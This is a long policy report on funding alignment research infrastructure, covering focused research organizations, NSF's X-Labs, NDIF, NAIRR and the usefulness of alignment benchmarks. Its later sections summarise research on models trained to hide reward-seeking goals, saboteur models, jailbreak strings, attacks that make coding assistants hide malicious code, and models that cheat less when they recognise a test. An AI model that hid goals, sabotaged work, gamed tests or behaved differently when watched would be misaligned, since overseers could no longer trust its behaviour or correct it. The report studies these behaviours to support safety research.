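The four philanthropies mostly funded institutions meant to last. A focused research organization (FRO), by contrast, is a non-profit team with a fixed term and budget, set up to build one tool or dataset. MIT traces the idea to the experiences of Adam Marblestone, Sam Rodriques and others who had tried to start large brain-mapping projects.

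Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues (2022) argued in *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups* that academia, investors and government laboratories all neglect medium-sized projects. The Federation of American Scientists attributes this to incentives. Universities reward publications and individual achievement, so a researcher gains little from joining a large team to build a machine that may not lead to a paper. Companies need something to sell, so they have little reason to make tools that anyone can use for free.

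The article proposed full-time teams of scientists, engineers and executives, with $20 million to $100 million for about five years. Each team would set its goals in advance, such as improving a measurement system's resolution tenfold or collecting a given amount of data.

Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research in 2021 to start focused research organizations. According to its *About us* page, it has raised almost $400 million for almost a dozen of them, or somewhat over $30 million each. Its funders include Sloan, Wellcome and CZI.

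In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick write that a project usually has 10 to 30 full-time staff, costs $20 million to $50 million, and lasts three to seven years. They look for a missing tool that would help a whole field and existing institutions could not easily build. To find these gaps, they interview scientists, pay fellows to write technical plans, and hold workshops. They think there are perhaps 100 to 200 suitable gaps across science. At $20 million to $50 million each, filling all of them would cost between $2 billion and $10 billion.

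A joint call with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, drew nearly 100 applications, from which the organisers chose five teams for a six-month residency. Two new organisations came out of the programme in April 2026. According to Convergent Research (2026), ARIA gave an initial £14 million to Meridial, which is building a microscope system to track connections in living brains, and £7 million to Echo Labs, which will measure and forecast the condition of ecosystems.

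Convergent asks each team to plan from the start how it will end. A tool can pass to a permanent non-profit, a government body or a company, whichever seems likely to attract the most users. Each team also recruits a committee of experts to help it find users.

### The record so far

The strongest technical result that Marblestone and Gamick report is from the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, a protein research group that described methods for analysing nearly 30 times as many samples in parallel. E11 Bio is working on an imaging system that it hopes will make mapping the brain's wiring 100 times cheaper. [C]Worthy has built models of how much carbon dioxide the oceans could remove from the air, and an established climate non-profit is helping to distribute them.

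The most widely used product is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. Lean has become important for AI systems that prove theorems, because people can rely on a checked proof without trusting the system that wrote it. Leonardo de Moura started Lean at Microsoft Research in 2013, and mathematicians had built a large library of checked results before the Lean FRO opened in 2023. The FRO gave an already successful tool a full-time team and helped it grow, so it deserves credit for some of Lean's later progress but not for creating Lean.

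Forest Neurotech, which develops ultrasound devices for the brain, saved months by using another company's chip. At its launch, it promised to share its tools and discoveries with other scientists, according to Business Wire. Two of its founders then helped start Merge Labs, a company working on connections between brains and computers, which raised about $250 million in January 2026 from investors including OpenAI. Convergent considers commercial use a good outcome, but a donor who paid for open tools would want to know how much of the later work stayed open.

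Marblestone and Gamick name no organisation that failed, but this is weak evidence of a low failure rate, because only about a dozen have launched and the first are only now reaching the end of their terms. They acknowledge that some founders were slow to make important decisions or release imperfect products, and that some teams struggled to raise more money partway through. Convergent now advises leaders to get executive coaching and hire experienced managers early. It also wants to start projects with just enough money to test the hardest step before committing to the full budget, which should make failures cheaper.

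The founders have an interest in presenting the model favorably, and few independent evaluations exist. A useful evaluation would compare the chosen projects with similar applicants that Convergent or ARIA narrowly rejected, and check whether universities or companies eventually built the same tools.

### Upkeep and milestones

The most obvious weakness of a temporary organisation is that its product may need upkeep after it closes, and the full cost of a dataset includes that upkeep. Covering the Sloan survey's $500,000 a year for data upkeep indefinitely would take a $12.5 million endowment that spends 4% of its value each year. That is 25 to 60% of a typical FRO's whole budget.

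Convergent replies that planning for a permanent home begins on the first day. This is better than hoping that users will eventually pay, as caBIG did. But a non-profit host has to keep finding donors, a government host can lose its budget, and a company may restrict access. One advantage of the limited term is that a team that must close can't keep maintaining an unused tool just to protect its own jobs.

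The other common objection is to milestones. A team can promise to scan a certain volume of brain tissue, but not to discover how memory works. Fixed targets may also reward a team for finishing something that is no longer needed.

Marblestone and Gamick partly agree. They first copied DARPA's detailed numerical goals but found that nobody could predict the right ones years ahead. Teams now keep a fixed long-term aim, change their short-term goals several times a year, and set points at which they will stop if the basic idea has failed. This suits uncertain work better, but it gives donors fewer fixed goals to hold a team to. Convergent sits on each organisation's board partly to deal with this, although it chose the projects itself and may be reluctant to close them.

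An alignment project can meet a measurable milestone without achieving its purpose. For example, a team could reach a target of 1,000 test models with deliberately hidden faults even if every auditing method that worked on them failed on real systems. Better targets would include how many outside groups use the models, and whether methods that score well on them also find faults that nobody planted. Evidence on the second target would be scarce at first, because researchers would need confirmed examples of unplanted faults.

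### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

The US government has now adopted part of the idea. In August 2025 Caleb Watney of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed 25 independent research organisations called X-Labs. According to the American Institute of Physics, each would receive $10 million to $50 million a year for seven years, which implies a total of $1.75 billion to $8.75 billion. NSF announced a similar programme, called Tech Labs, that December. The Scientist's *NSF Announces New Tech Labs Initiative* said the programme would add to grants for individual researchers rather than replace them.

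In May 2026 NSF relaunched the programme as X-Labs, with $1.5 billion over ten years. That averages $150 million a year, enough for only three laboratories at the maximum award. Adam Russell, who runs the programme, told Ruiz (2026) in *A New Model for Science Funding* that he had followed the discussion since the early days of FROs and wanted to see whether government could fund teams instead of projects.

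NSF's call for proposals sets out the stages:

1. In Phase 0, a team gets up to $1.5 million for 9 to 12 months to develop its plan and prove that it can operate independently.
2. In Phase 1, the teams that pass a review get up to $50 million a year for about two to three years.
3. In Phase 2, NSF renews the best teams for a period that varies.

NSF pays only when a team completes an agreed milestone, but teams can ask to renegotiate milestones as technology changes. A laboratory must control its own money, hiring and intellectual property without needing approval from a parent university or company. By the end of Phase 2, NSF expects a successful laboratory to have outside support or to have finished its mission and become something else. In some cases, NSF may pay for a third phase.

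X-Labs are more commercial than the organisations Convergent started. NSF wants them to go beyond papers and datasets and produce technology ready for private investors. Its call excludes proposals whose main purpose is to build a testbed or data centre, and technologies that already attract substantial private investment. The first exclusion would probably rule out a shared set of AI models for testing safety methods, and NSF might decide that the second does too.

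The topics are no more promising for alignment. The first two were scientific instruments and quantum systems. In September 2026 NSF added AI for physical systems and previewed two more, one on biological sequences and their functions and one on the physical limits of computing. NSF had hoped to select teams in the first half of 2026. A team that started Phase 0 in December 2026 and took the normal time for each stage would finish Phase 1 between late 2029 and late 2030.

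### Alignment work in this form

None of the ten American organisations that Convergent Research lists has alignment or interpretability as its stated aim. It files two under artificial intelligence: CHI-FRO, which is building computer models of the human mind, and E11 Bio. E11 Bio may be relevant to alignment because its chief executive, Andrew Payne, and Marblestone have proposed using brain maps for that purpose. Both men's organisations would benefit if funders accepted the proposal, which depends on the uncertain claim that understanding brains will help people control AI.

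Lean could also help more directly, by making the software around an AI system safer. Engineers can write a precise rule for a program, such as never sending a password over a network, and have Lean check a proof that the code obeys it. This is much harder to do for the model itself, because nobody has a precise definition of behaviour such as honesty.

There are signs of wider interest. ARIA's call with Convergent included mathematics for safe AI, and one of the five residency teams worked on computer hardware that could help enforce rules on AI. Marblestone and Gamick say they are looking into possible organisations to work on controlling AI systems. Several of Convergent's funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving, also support AI safety, so funding may not be the main obstacle for a good proposal.

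Time could be a bigger problem. If a team chose its AI models and faults at the start of a three-year project, and the data lost half their usefulness every eight months, they would be only about 5% as useful by the end. An alignment FRO would need to release a first version of its data within months and keep replacing it. Its donors would need to decide before the term ended who would pay for the next replacement.

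## Shared access to the internals of large models: NDIF and the NAIRR pilot

The US government already supports two shared resources that alignment researchers can use. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs outside researchers' experiments on the internals of large AI models. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers computing time, data and access to models for work on any aspect of AI. Both started in 2024, so their record is short.

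### Why model internals need special equipment

To run a model quickly, a computer has to hold all of its weights in the memory of its GPUs. Researchers commonly store each weight, or parameter, in two bytes. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them:

405 billion × 2 bytes = 810 billion bytes, or 810 gigabytes

An Nvidia H100, a GPU that many AI researchers use, has about 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill ten of these chips and part of an eleventh. A model with 70 billion parameters needs only 140 gigabytes, which a well-equipped university laboratory can manage. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues explain that above that size, researchers usually have to split the model across several machines and adapt their experiment to the split version. Few small groups have both the hardware and the engineers for this.

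Paid services such as ChatGPT spare their customers this work, but NDIF's *The Fabric* points out that they provide only "black-box" access. The customer sends an input and receives an output, but can't see the model's weights or activations. If the model gives a false answer, a researcher can't tell from the output alone whether it had represented the right answer internally, which would suggest deception rather than ignorance.

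### How an experiment runs on NDIF

1. The researcher writes the experiment on an ordinary computer using NNsight, a free software library from the NDIF team. The code names a model, a prompt, the activations to read and any values to change.
2. NNsight converts the code into an intervention graph, which lists the researcher's operations and the points in the model's calculation where each one reads or changes a value.
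3. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, which already has a copy of the model.
4. NDIF runs the prompt through the model and carries out the researcher's operations at the listed points.
5. NDIF sends back only the values the researcher asked to save, such as the activations from one layer or the model's altered output.

In one example, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the prompt "The truth is the" to the smallest Llama 3.1 model, which has 8 billion parameters. When they set three of the many thousands of values in a middle layer to 10, the model produces "lie" instead of "truth". Reading these values, called activations, can show that some tend to be high when a model produces a false statement, and changing them tests whether they affect the output.

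One loaded copy of a model can serve many people because NDIF applies each researcher's changes only to that researcher's request. The stored weights stay the same, so the next user gets the original model. Many experiments take less than a second of computing time. GPUs reserved for a researcher who needed the model for ten minutes a day would sit idle more than 99% of the time.

Older arrangements were less efficient. On an ordinary research cluster, each team reserves its own machines and loads its own copy of the model. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, also needed a separate copy for each user, because users could run any code and one user's code could have interfered with another's. Petals spreads a model over volunteers' computers, but a researcher who wants to change an activation has to download the activation, edit it and send it back.

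In its developers' tests, NDIF ran experiments of this kind much faster than Petals. It was also faster than a reserved machine for models with 3 billion parameters or more, though that comparison only went up to 66 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest model NDIF hosts.

### NDIF's funding, models and users

NSF announced a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for NDIF in 2024. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a record of the award, shows that NSF had committed $6.2 million of this by August 2025 and that the grant ends in April 2028. NDIF planned to use DeltaAI, a cluster at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. It now says it uses Delta, another cluster at the same centre, and lists 32 GPUs there. Eight of them are H200s with about 1,130 gigabytes of memory in total, which is enough for Llama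 3.1 405B but not for a second model of the same size.

In 2026 NDIF's website listed DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Another version of the site also listed a small OpenAI model and an image generator. Access is free, but users need a US affiliation or a collaborator who has one. Anyone in the world can run NNsight on their own hardware.

On its front page, NDIF credits itself and NNsight together with more than 110 published papers, while a list of research using NDIF has 32. The larger figure probably includes work by people who ran NNsight on their own machines and never used the shared models. Any estimate of the service's cost per paper could therefore be wrong by a factor of more than three. NDIF also reports more than 100 universities and laboratories and a chat forum with over 1,200 members, but neither figure measures how many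 people run experiments on it.

### The NAIRR pilot

NSF launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024. It has 13 other federal agencies and 28 companies and non-profits as partners, and most of them contribute equipment, data or expertise instead of money. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, and NASA offered datasets. NSF lists these contributions from companies, among others:

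| Company | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing |
| Microsoft | $20 million of cloud computing credits, plus access to advanced models |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million of credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects, and up to $250,000 for colleges that serve minority students |
| Anthropic | Access to Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |

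Dempsey (2026), in *Pushing the boundaries of AI development*, puts the private contributions at about $100 million. The credits from OpenAI and Anthropic pay for ordinary access to their models, which doesn't let researchers see the internals. Contributing companies also benefit, since students who learn on their chips or models may keep using them.

In the first NAIRR Pilot call, researchers applied with a proposal of up to three pages for a project that would take no more than six months. Reviewers considered how well the project fitted the call's theme, whether its method was feasible, whether it needed advanced computing, and whether the team was ready to start. Successful teams had to make their results public.

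Demand exceeded supply from the start. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource* reported that reviewers had approved of 50 proposals, more than the pilot could then support. Antypas's *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (2025) says that by April 2025 researchers had made over 600 requests and NSF had approved 350. *One Year In*, by OpenMined, a non-profit partner, says that applicants had asked for nearly 100 million GPU-hours, equivalent to about 11,400 GPUs running continuously for a year. Because the time is free, applicants may have asked for more than they would pay for, so this figure may overstate how much they value it.

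OpenMined's *Two Years In* also describes early delays in the review process and rejections that applicants had no clear way to appeal, though it says the process improved in the second year. NSF has since added a faster track for small projects and a track for long collaborations with partners.

By September 2026 NAIRR had supported more than 800 research projects. NSF's totals don't separate safety research from the rest. The first call gave priority to "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", including interpretability and methods for checking that models meet safety guarantees. Later work was broader, and NSF's showcase projects include identifying crop pests and planning cancer treatment.

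The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimated that 10 to 15% of NSF's AI funding between 2018 and 2022 went to trustworthy AI. If NAIRR had the same proportion, 80 to 120 of its 800 projects would be on trustworthy AI. But that category includes fairness and privacy, so the number of alignment projects would be smaller.

### From pilot to operations centre

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026). On 1 September NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The centre will receive $35 million over five years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). It will run a single website for applications, train users and coordinate the partners.

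That is $7 million a year for staff and services. GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, a summary of NSF's call for proposals, says the award doesn't cover research or the purchase of infrastructure. NAIRR's users will still depend on government computers and on companies that can stop contributing. According to OpenMined, a bill to establish NAIRR in law was before Congress in March 2026, a year after it was reintroduced.

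NAIRR therefore has support for part of its upkeep but no regular supply of new machines. Astronomers can keep using a telescope with an old mirror if it has a permanent staff, but AI researchers need larger computers as models grow.

### What the research has found

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes a University of Louisiana at Lafayette study of AI coding assistants. The researchers built a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether an attacker could manipulate an assistant into hiding malicious code in normal-looking programs. They concluded that attackers could target the assistant instead of the software it writes. The finding is useful for alignment because a company might rely on such an assistant to write the code that monitors its other models.

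Researchers at Cornell University used NAIRR computing to build KnotGym, a simulated environment in which AI systems look at pictures of a rope and try to tie, untie or rearrange it. The systems they trained did well at untying simple knots and worse as the knots became more complex. This finding is about the limits of AI, but the next step would be to make the systems better at knots, so shared computing can advance capabilities even when a project begins as an evaluation.

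NSF says that many teams would have found such work difficult or impossible without NAIRR. That is plausible for a small university, but the two examples don't show what these teams would have done otherwise. NSF could get better evidence by checking how many narrowly rejected teams still did the research they had proposed.

### What the instrument cannot observe

NAIRR works much like a synchrotron or other user facility. NDIF is closer to the Sloan survey's database, because anyone with an account can query it without a panel's approval. According to OpenMined, David Bau, who leads NDIF, has argued that NAIRR should likewise become the basis for a research community and not just "a shopping bag for GPUs".

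Even with more GPUs, NDIF's users couldn't examine the most powerful AI models, because the companies that own them don't release the weights. Astronomers don't face this restriction when they point a telescope at the brightest galaxies in its field of view. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, the leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models.

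The models NDIF hosts are also getting old. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* lists much larger open-weight models from 2026, including one from Meta with 816 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion. At two bytes per parameter, V4 Pro would need 3,200 gigabytes, almost three times the memory of NDIF's eight H200s. Engineers can compress the weights to fit, but compression may slightly change the activations researchers want to study.

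Jetstream2, another computing service for US researchers, replaces its hosted models quickly. Its *Inference Service Overview* records that it added DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and removed it in May 2026. Jetstream2 kept one version of Llama for less than six months. A service for studying models' internals has a reason to keep old models longer, so that researchers can repeat experiments on them, but each old model takes up memory or storage that a newer one could use.

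Demand for NDIF among alignment researchers therefore depends partly on how closely open-weight models resemble closed ones. Faults in open-weight models matter in their own right, because anyone can keep running these models even if the developer withdraws them. But a funder who is mainly worried about the most powerful closed systems needs findings that also apply to those systems.

### Structured access and findings that carry over

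Structured access is one way around the problem. A company lets outsiders run approved experiments on a closed model without giving them the weights. Bucknall and Trager made the case for it in 2023, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues designed their system partly to meet that need. NNsight sends a description of an experiment to the machine running the model, so a company could host the same kind of service on its own machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think this is technically feasible and have encouraged companies to do it.

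Secrecy is the main difficulty. Many steps in a language model multiply a list of inputs, x, by a table of weights, W, to produce outputs:

y = Wx

If x contains 10,000 numbers, someone who records x and y for 10,000 sufficiently different inputs can calculate every weight in the table. A company that let outsiders read any activation would gradually give its model away. It could instead return only summary results, and NDIF can already calculate a score on its own servers and send back only that score. This would allow many experiments but rule out open-ended exploration, and outsiders would have to trust that the company had used the same model it sells.

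Companies also need a reason to offer such access. Anthropic built Garçon, a tool of this kind, for its own staff, so engineering is probably a smaller obstacle than the risk of leaks and embarrassing results. A government could make access a condition of its contracts, and a funder could pay for the secure servers.

Some findings made without access to closed models still apply to them. In 2023 Zou, Wang and colleagues used the internals of open-weight models to construct strings of text that made those models ignore their safeguards. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5, a closed model, but rarely on Claude 2. Research on open-weight models can therefore uncover weaknesses in closed ones, though the results vary a great deal from one company to another. Two models can share a weakness without sharing the internal mechanism behind it, so the result is weaker evidence that a deception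 detector built on Llama would work on a closed model.

Researchers can be more confident that a result will hold on closed models if they reproduce it on open-weight models from several developers, though agreement between AI models needs the same caution as agreement between climate models. A company could test this directly by running a published NNsight experiment on its own closed model and reporting whether the result held. The test would cost the company little and reveal few secrets, and funders would learn how much research on open-weight models is worth to them.

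## Whether alignment research meets the conditions

A researcher who uses NDIF to build a deception detector still needs to test it on examples where someone already knows whether the model is deceiving. Such examples would provide a checkable answer key, the first of the seven candidate conditions. Alignment researchers mostly have to create their own answer keys, whereas biologists could get theirs by measuring proteins.

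### Planted faults and blind audits

Researchers can make an answer key by training a model to have a particular fault. They call the result a model organism, by analogy with the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. In a blind auditing game, a second group looks for the fault without knowing what it is.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a game that Anthropic ran in 2025. The game involved reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training to make high-scoring kinds of answer more common.

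1. One group invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving recipes a higher score if they contain chocolate.
2. It trained a language model on made-up articles about all 52 flaws, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.
3. It checked that the model also exploited the other five. This suggested that the model had learned a general tendency to seek high scores, and not just 47 separate habits.
4. It trained the model to hide this tendency when questioned.
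5. Four teams that knew none of this investigated the model over two or three days. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of the odd behaviour and identify more than 90% of the flaws.

| Team | What the team used | Researcher-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model internals and training data | 1.5 | Succeeded |
| 2 | Model internals and training data | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Prompts and training data | 10 | Succeeded |
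| 4 | Prompts only | More than 70 | Failed, finding fewer than 15% of the behaviours |

The hours given for the first three teams are the time they took to find the made-up articles, which quickly led them to the rest. Team 3 succeeded without examining the model's internals, so access to training data seems to have mattered more. But Team 4 also differed from the others because its members came from outside Anthropic, and four teams are too few to separate the two explanations.

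The game may have been too easy for the teams with data, because some of the documents they received, about one in 10,000, described the invented flaws. Marks and colleagues found that a simple search by meaning could have replaced the fastest team's more advanced method. A flaw that arises by accident may have no document describing it.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a second game with five models, three of which the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs. The auditor classified all five correctly. The agent's own report and average scores pointed to only one saboteur, because the clearest evidence was lost among the thousands of transcripts. This test was also easy, since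 nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage.

Once people have learned which behaviour was planted in a model, they can't be tested on that model again. *AuditBench*, the set of 56 models with planted behaviours, avoids this problem by using an automated investigator, which can guess up to ten times about each model. The investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% when it also had the best additional tool. Across all the tools, it succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind of model and 22.2% on the hardest.

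### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a fault by training a finished model a little more on a narrow set of examples. This can leave traces that a natural fault would not. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models' activations before and after such training, using ordinary web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. The differences still pointed to the subject of the training. An automated investigator with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as one that could only send prompts, and over 30 times better at identifying details.

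Mixing ordinary text into the training examples removed most of this trace, but other differences may remain. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted behaviours in 61 small models using seven training methods. How easily interpretability tools found a behaviour depended heavily on the training method, even after the team allowed for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. The behaviours were often harder to find when the team mixed the training examples into the model's original training, which is probably closer to how natural faults arise.

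On the hardest models in *AuditBench*, 9 of the 12 additional tools, including some that had helped on easier models, did worse than ordinary chatting. A funder who relied on one kind of planted fault could choose the wrong tool. This problem is more serious than the one ImageNet had with its new test images, which barely changed the ranking of the programs.

Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) object more broadly in *Position* that many studies of misalignment use unclear concepts and need stronger evidence before anyone bases regulation or decisions about releasing a model on them. Researchers who disagree about what counts as deception, for example, will also disagree about which answers to label deceptive.

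Planted faults are still useful for ruling out tools, since a tool that can't find an easy planted fault is unlikely to find a subtle natural one. To show that a tool works on natural faults, researchers need confirmed natural cases, and companies have a few. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. Even at that rate, a company that searched millions of outputs could build a useful collection.

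### Models that recognise a test

An answer key also loses value if models behave differently when someone is scoring them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested how well 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

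This ability matters only if it changes what a model does. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the instructions began with a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line made little difference, with rates of 57% and 53%. The experiment was quick and used a single task, but it illustrates the problem:

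measured rate = p × 7% + (1 − p) × 34%

Suppose a model would cheat 34% of the time in real use and on tests it doesn't recognise, but 7% of the time on tests it does recognise. If the share of tests it recognises rises from 50% to 90% as models improve, the measured cheating rate would fall by about half, from 20.5% to 9.7%, while the rate in real use would still be 34%.

Safety tests can also make models look worse than they are in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference to its score, but telling it what the test measured did, and correct and false descriptions changed the score in opposite directions. Researchers therefore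 can't correct for test recognition by subtracting a standard amount.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* similarly argues that open models' ability to detect a test and their tendency to behave differently in one don't always go together. Developers would need to measure both. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic reported signs that test recognition had shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its Mythos 5.2 model, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier models, but Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse.

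### Where automated research works

AI agents can already do some alignment research, and their results so far show how much depends on having an answer key. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents ten failures that benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery and invented facts. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small open-weight models for about 30 minutes at a time, and used the scores to choose what to try next. For each benchmark, the score was:

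share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A method that raised a score from 40 to 70 out of 100 closed half the gap to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined them so that a method scored zero if it did not improve every one.

The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues compared them with 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't see how their ideas scored and try again, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored methods.

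Good benchmarks made this possible, but each failure needed more than one, because when agents worked on only a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to other tests. Monitoring also detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including some in which agents built training data to imitate the benchmark. A funder who wants automated research to succeed should therefore pay for several independent tests of each failure and keep at least one of them secret.

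Much alignment research has no score of this kind. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better of two research proposals and compared their choices with the judgements of experienced safety researchers. The best model agreed with the experts on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The margin of error on the model's result is about 10 percentage points, so the model may have done little better than guessing.

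The labels are also a weak standard for checking answers. Before discussing the proposals, researchers agreed only about 53% of the time. Agreement rose to 77% after Baig and colleagues had the researchers talk through their disagreements and kept only pairs with confident judgements and clearly different scores. The labels still record which proposal experts preferred, not which one would have led to safer AI. Alignment thus meets the first condition for faults that researchers can define and measure, but not for harder questions, such as whether a safety plan will work on a system that nobody has built.

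### A moving target

Alignment research fails the second condition most clearly, because data about particular models go out of date so quickly. For example, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost no recognition of tests to nearly the level of American models in a few months. peralice had written that models often keep cheating when they are obviously being tested, but four days later found an exception in a new model.

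### What developers share and withhold

Safety researchers share a lot of their work. The *AuditBench* team released its models, training data and investigator, and Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides an open version of the model from Anthropic's first auditing game, along with its datasets. *TASTE* is available to safety researchers who fill in a form, which is a reasonable precaution because developers could train on the test.

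Companies share much less about the products that people use. Anthropic describes the training data for its latest models as a proprietary mix, and it ran most of its safety tests itself, with some outside testers. In the first auditing game, only the teams with training data succeeded. Outside auditors of a real product usually lack that data, as did the team that failed.

The sharing also depends heavily on one company. Anthropic's staff or research fellows worked on both auditing games, *AuditBench*, *TASTE* and the study of automated researchers. That is to Anthropic's credit, but a change in its policy could end much of the sharing. Journals and funders have little power to make other companies replace what would be lost.

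### Complementary inputs

Computing power limits some of this work less than it limits research on the largest models. Each method in the automated research study needed only one GPU for half an hour. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPU, while Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour. If AI agents can supply many ideas cheaply, good tests become scarcer than ideas, and the return on building them rises. This may be the best new argument for alignment infrastructure, although it applies only to measurable failures.

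Skilled people are still necessary. A human had to read the transcripts to catch two of the three saboteurs. Giving the *AuditBench* investigator a good tool often wasn't enough. In two thirds of the runs that offered a particular text-generation tool, the investigator never used it.

### Who pays now

The Alignment Project has grown since its launch. OpenAI announced a grant of $7.5 million (about £5.6 million) to the project and said the fund totaled more than £27 million from public, philanthropic and industry backers. Projects may also get computing power and expert support.

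OpenAI's grant will fund additional projects that reviewers have already vetted. The company has no say in the selection, so its conflict of interest is smaller than if it were paying for a test of its own models. However, these are project grants. A team could use one to build a dataset but couldn't rely on it to keep the dataset up to date for years, a problem CASP also had.

Moving all of this money into infrastructure could also narrow the research it supports. OpenAI wants the fund to support a wide range of ideas, including ones that would still matter if today's methods stopped working, but a popular shared dataset could draw researchers toward the questions it makes easiest to study (the streetlight effect). Upkeep would probably need separate, longer grants, which few funders seem to offer. The fifth condition is therefore mostly unmet, though funders could meet it more easily than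 the others.

### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

Safety benchmarks yield the intended returns only if a better score means a safer model. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether safety scores simply rise as models become more capable. They combined the results of 12 capability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, into one capability score for each of 26 chat models. They then compared the models' ranking by capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated.

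Many of the correlations were high. Two popular measures of alignment with human preferences, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, had correlations of 78.7% and 62.1%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A company could therefore improve its results on these "alignment" measures just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such gains as progress on safety.

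If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, companies would probably have improved them anyway, so paying for the benchmark may change little even if the property it measures is important. Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which benchmarks would track capability, and recommend that developers measure and report the correlation.

Later results suggest that some kinds of safety don't automatically improve as models become more capable. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 more capable than earlier models but less honest under pressure than its recent ones, because it more often followed instructions to lie when the harm seemed low. But on one test, it resisted malicious instructions hidden in the material it read better than any other Anthropic model. The earlier test of rule-breaking agents also gave mixed results. A benchmark for honesty under pressure could therefore give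 a safety funder information that capability tests don't.

The automated researchers' work shows that training can change safety scores directly, without a more capable model. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general abilities, but their check would not have caught capability spillover, in which a method increases those abilities. Half an hour of training probably adds little capability to a small model, but a funder who worries about spillover should test for gains as well as losses.

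### Payoff lag

This is the most encouraging of the later conditions. Anthropic's first auditing game, the open version of its model and *AuditBench* all appeared within about a year. Chen and colleagues let agents train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model at the time. Using about 2,400 training examples, the agents brought it close to the released model's scores on the ten failures. Better tests could therefore influence a major product within months if its developer chose to use them.

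These are early uses, and nobody has yet shown that they made AI systems safer in practice. Under the shortest forecasts for advanced AI, even a two-year project would finish too late.

### Three proposals

Suppose a funder receives three proposals. The first is a static benchmark for testing lie detectors, made up of public answers from AI models, each labelled honest or deceptive. The second is a renewable library, whose staff would keep planting new faults in recent open-weight models and reveal each fault only after auditors had submitted their findings. The third is a shared facility for studying model internals, a larger version of NDIF that would also run approved experiments on closed models if companies agreed.

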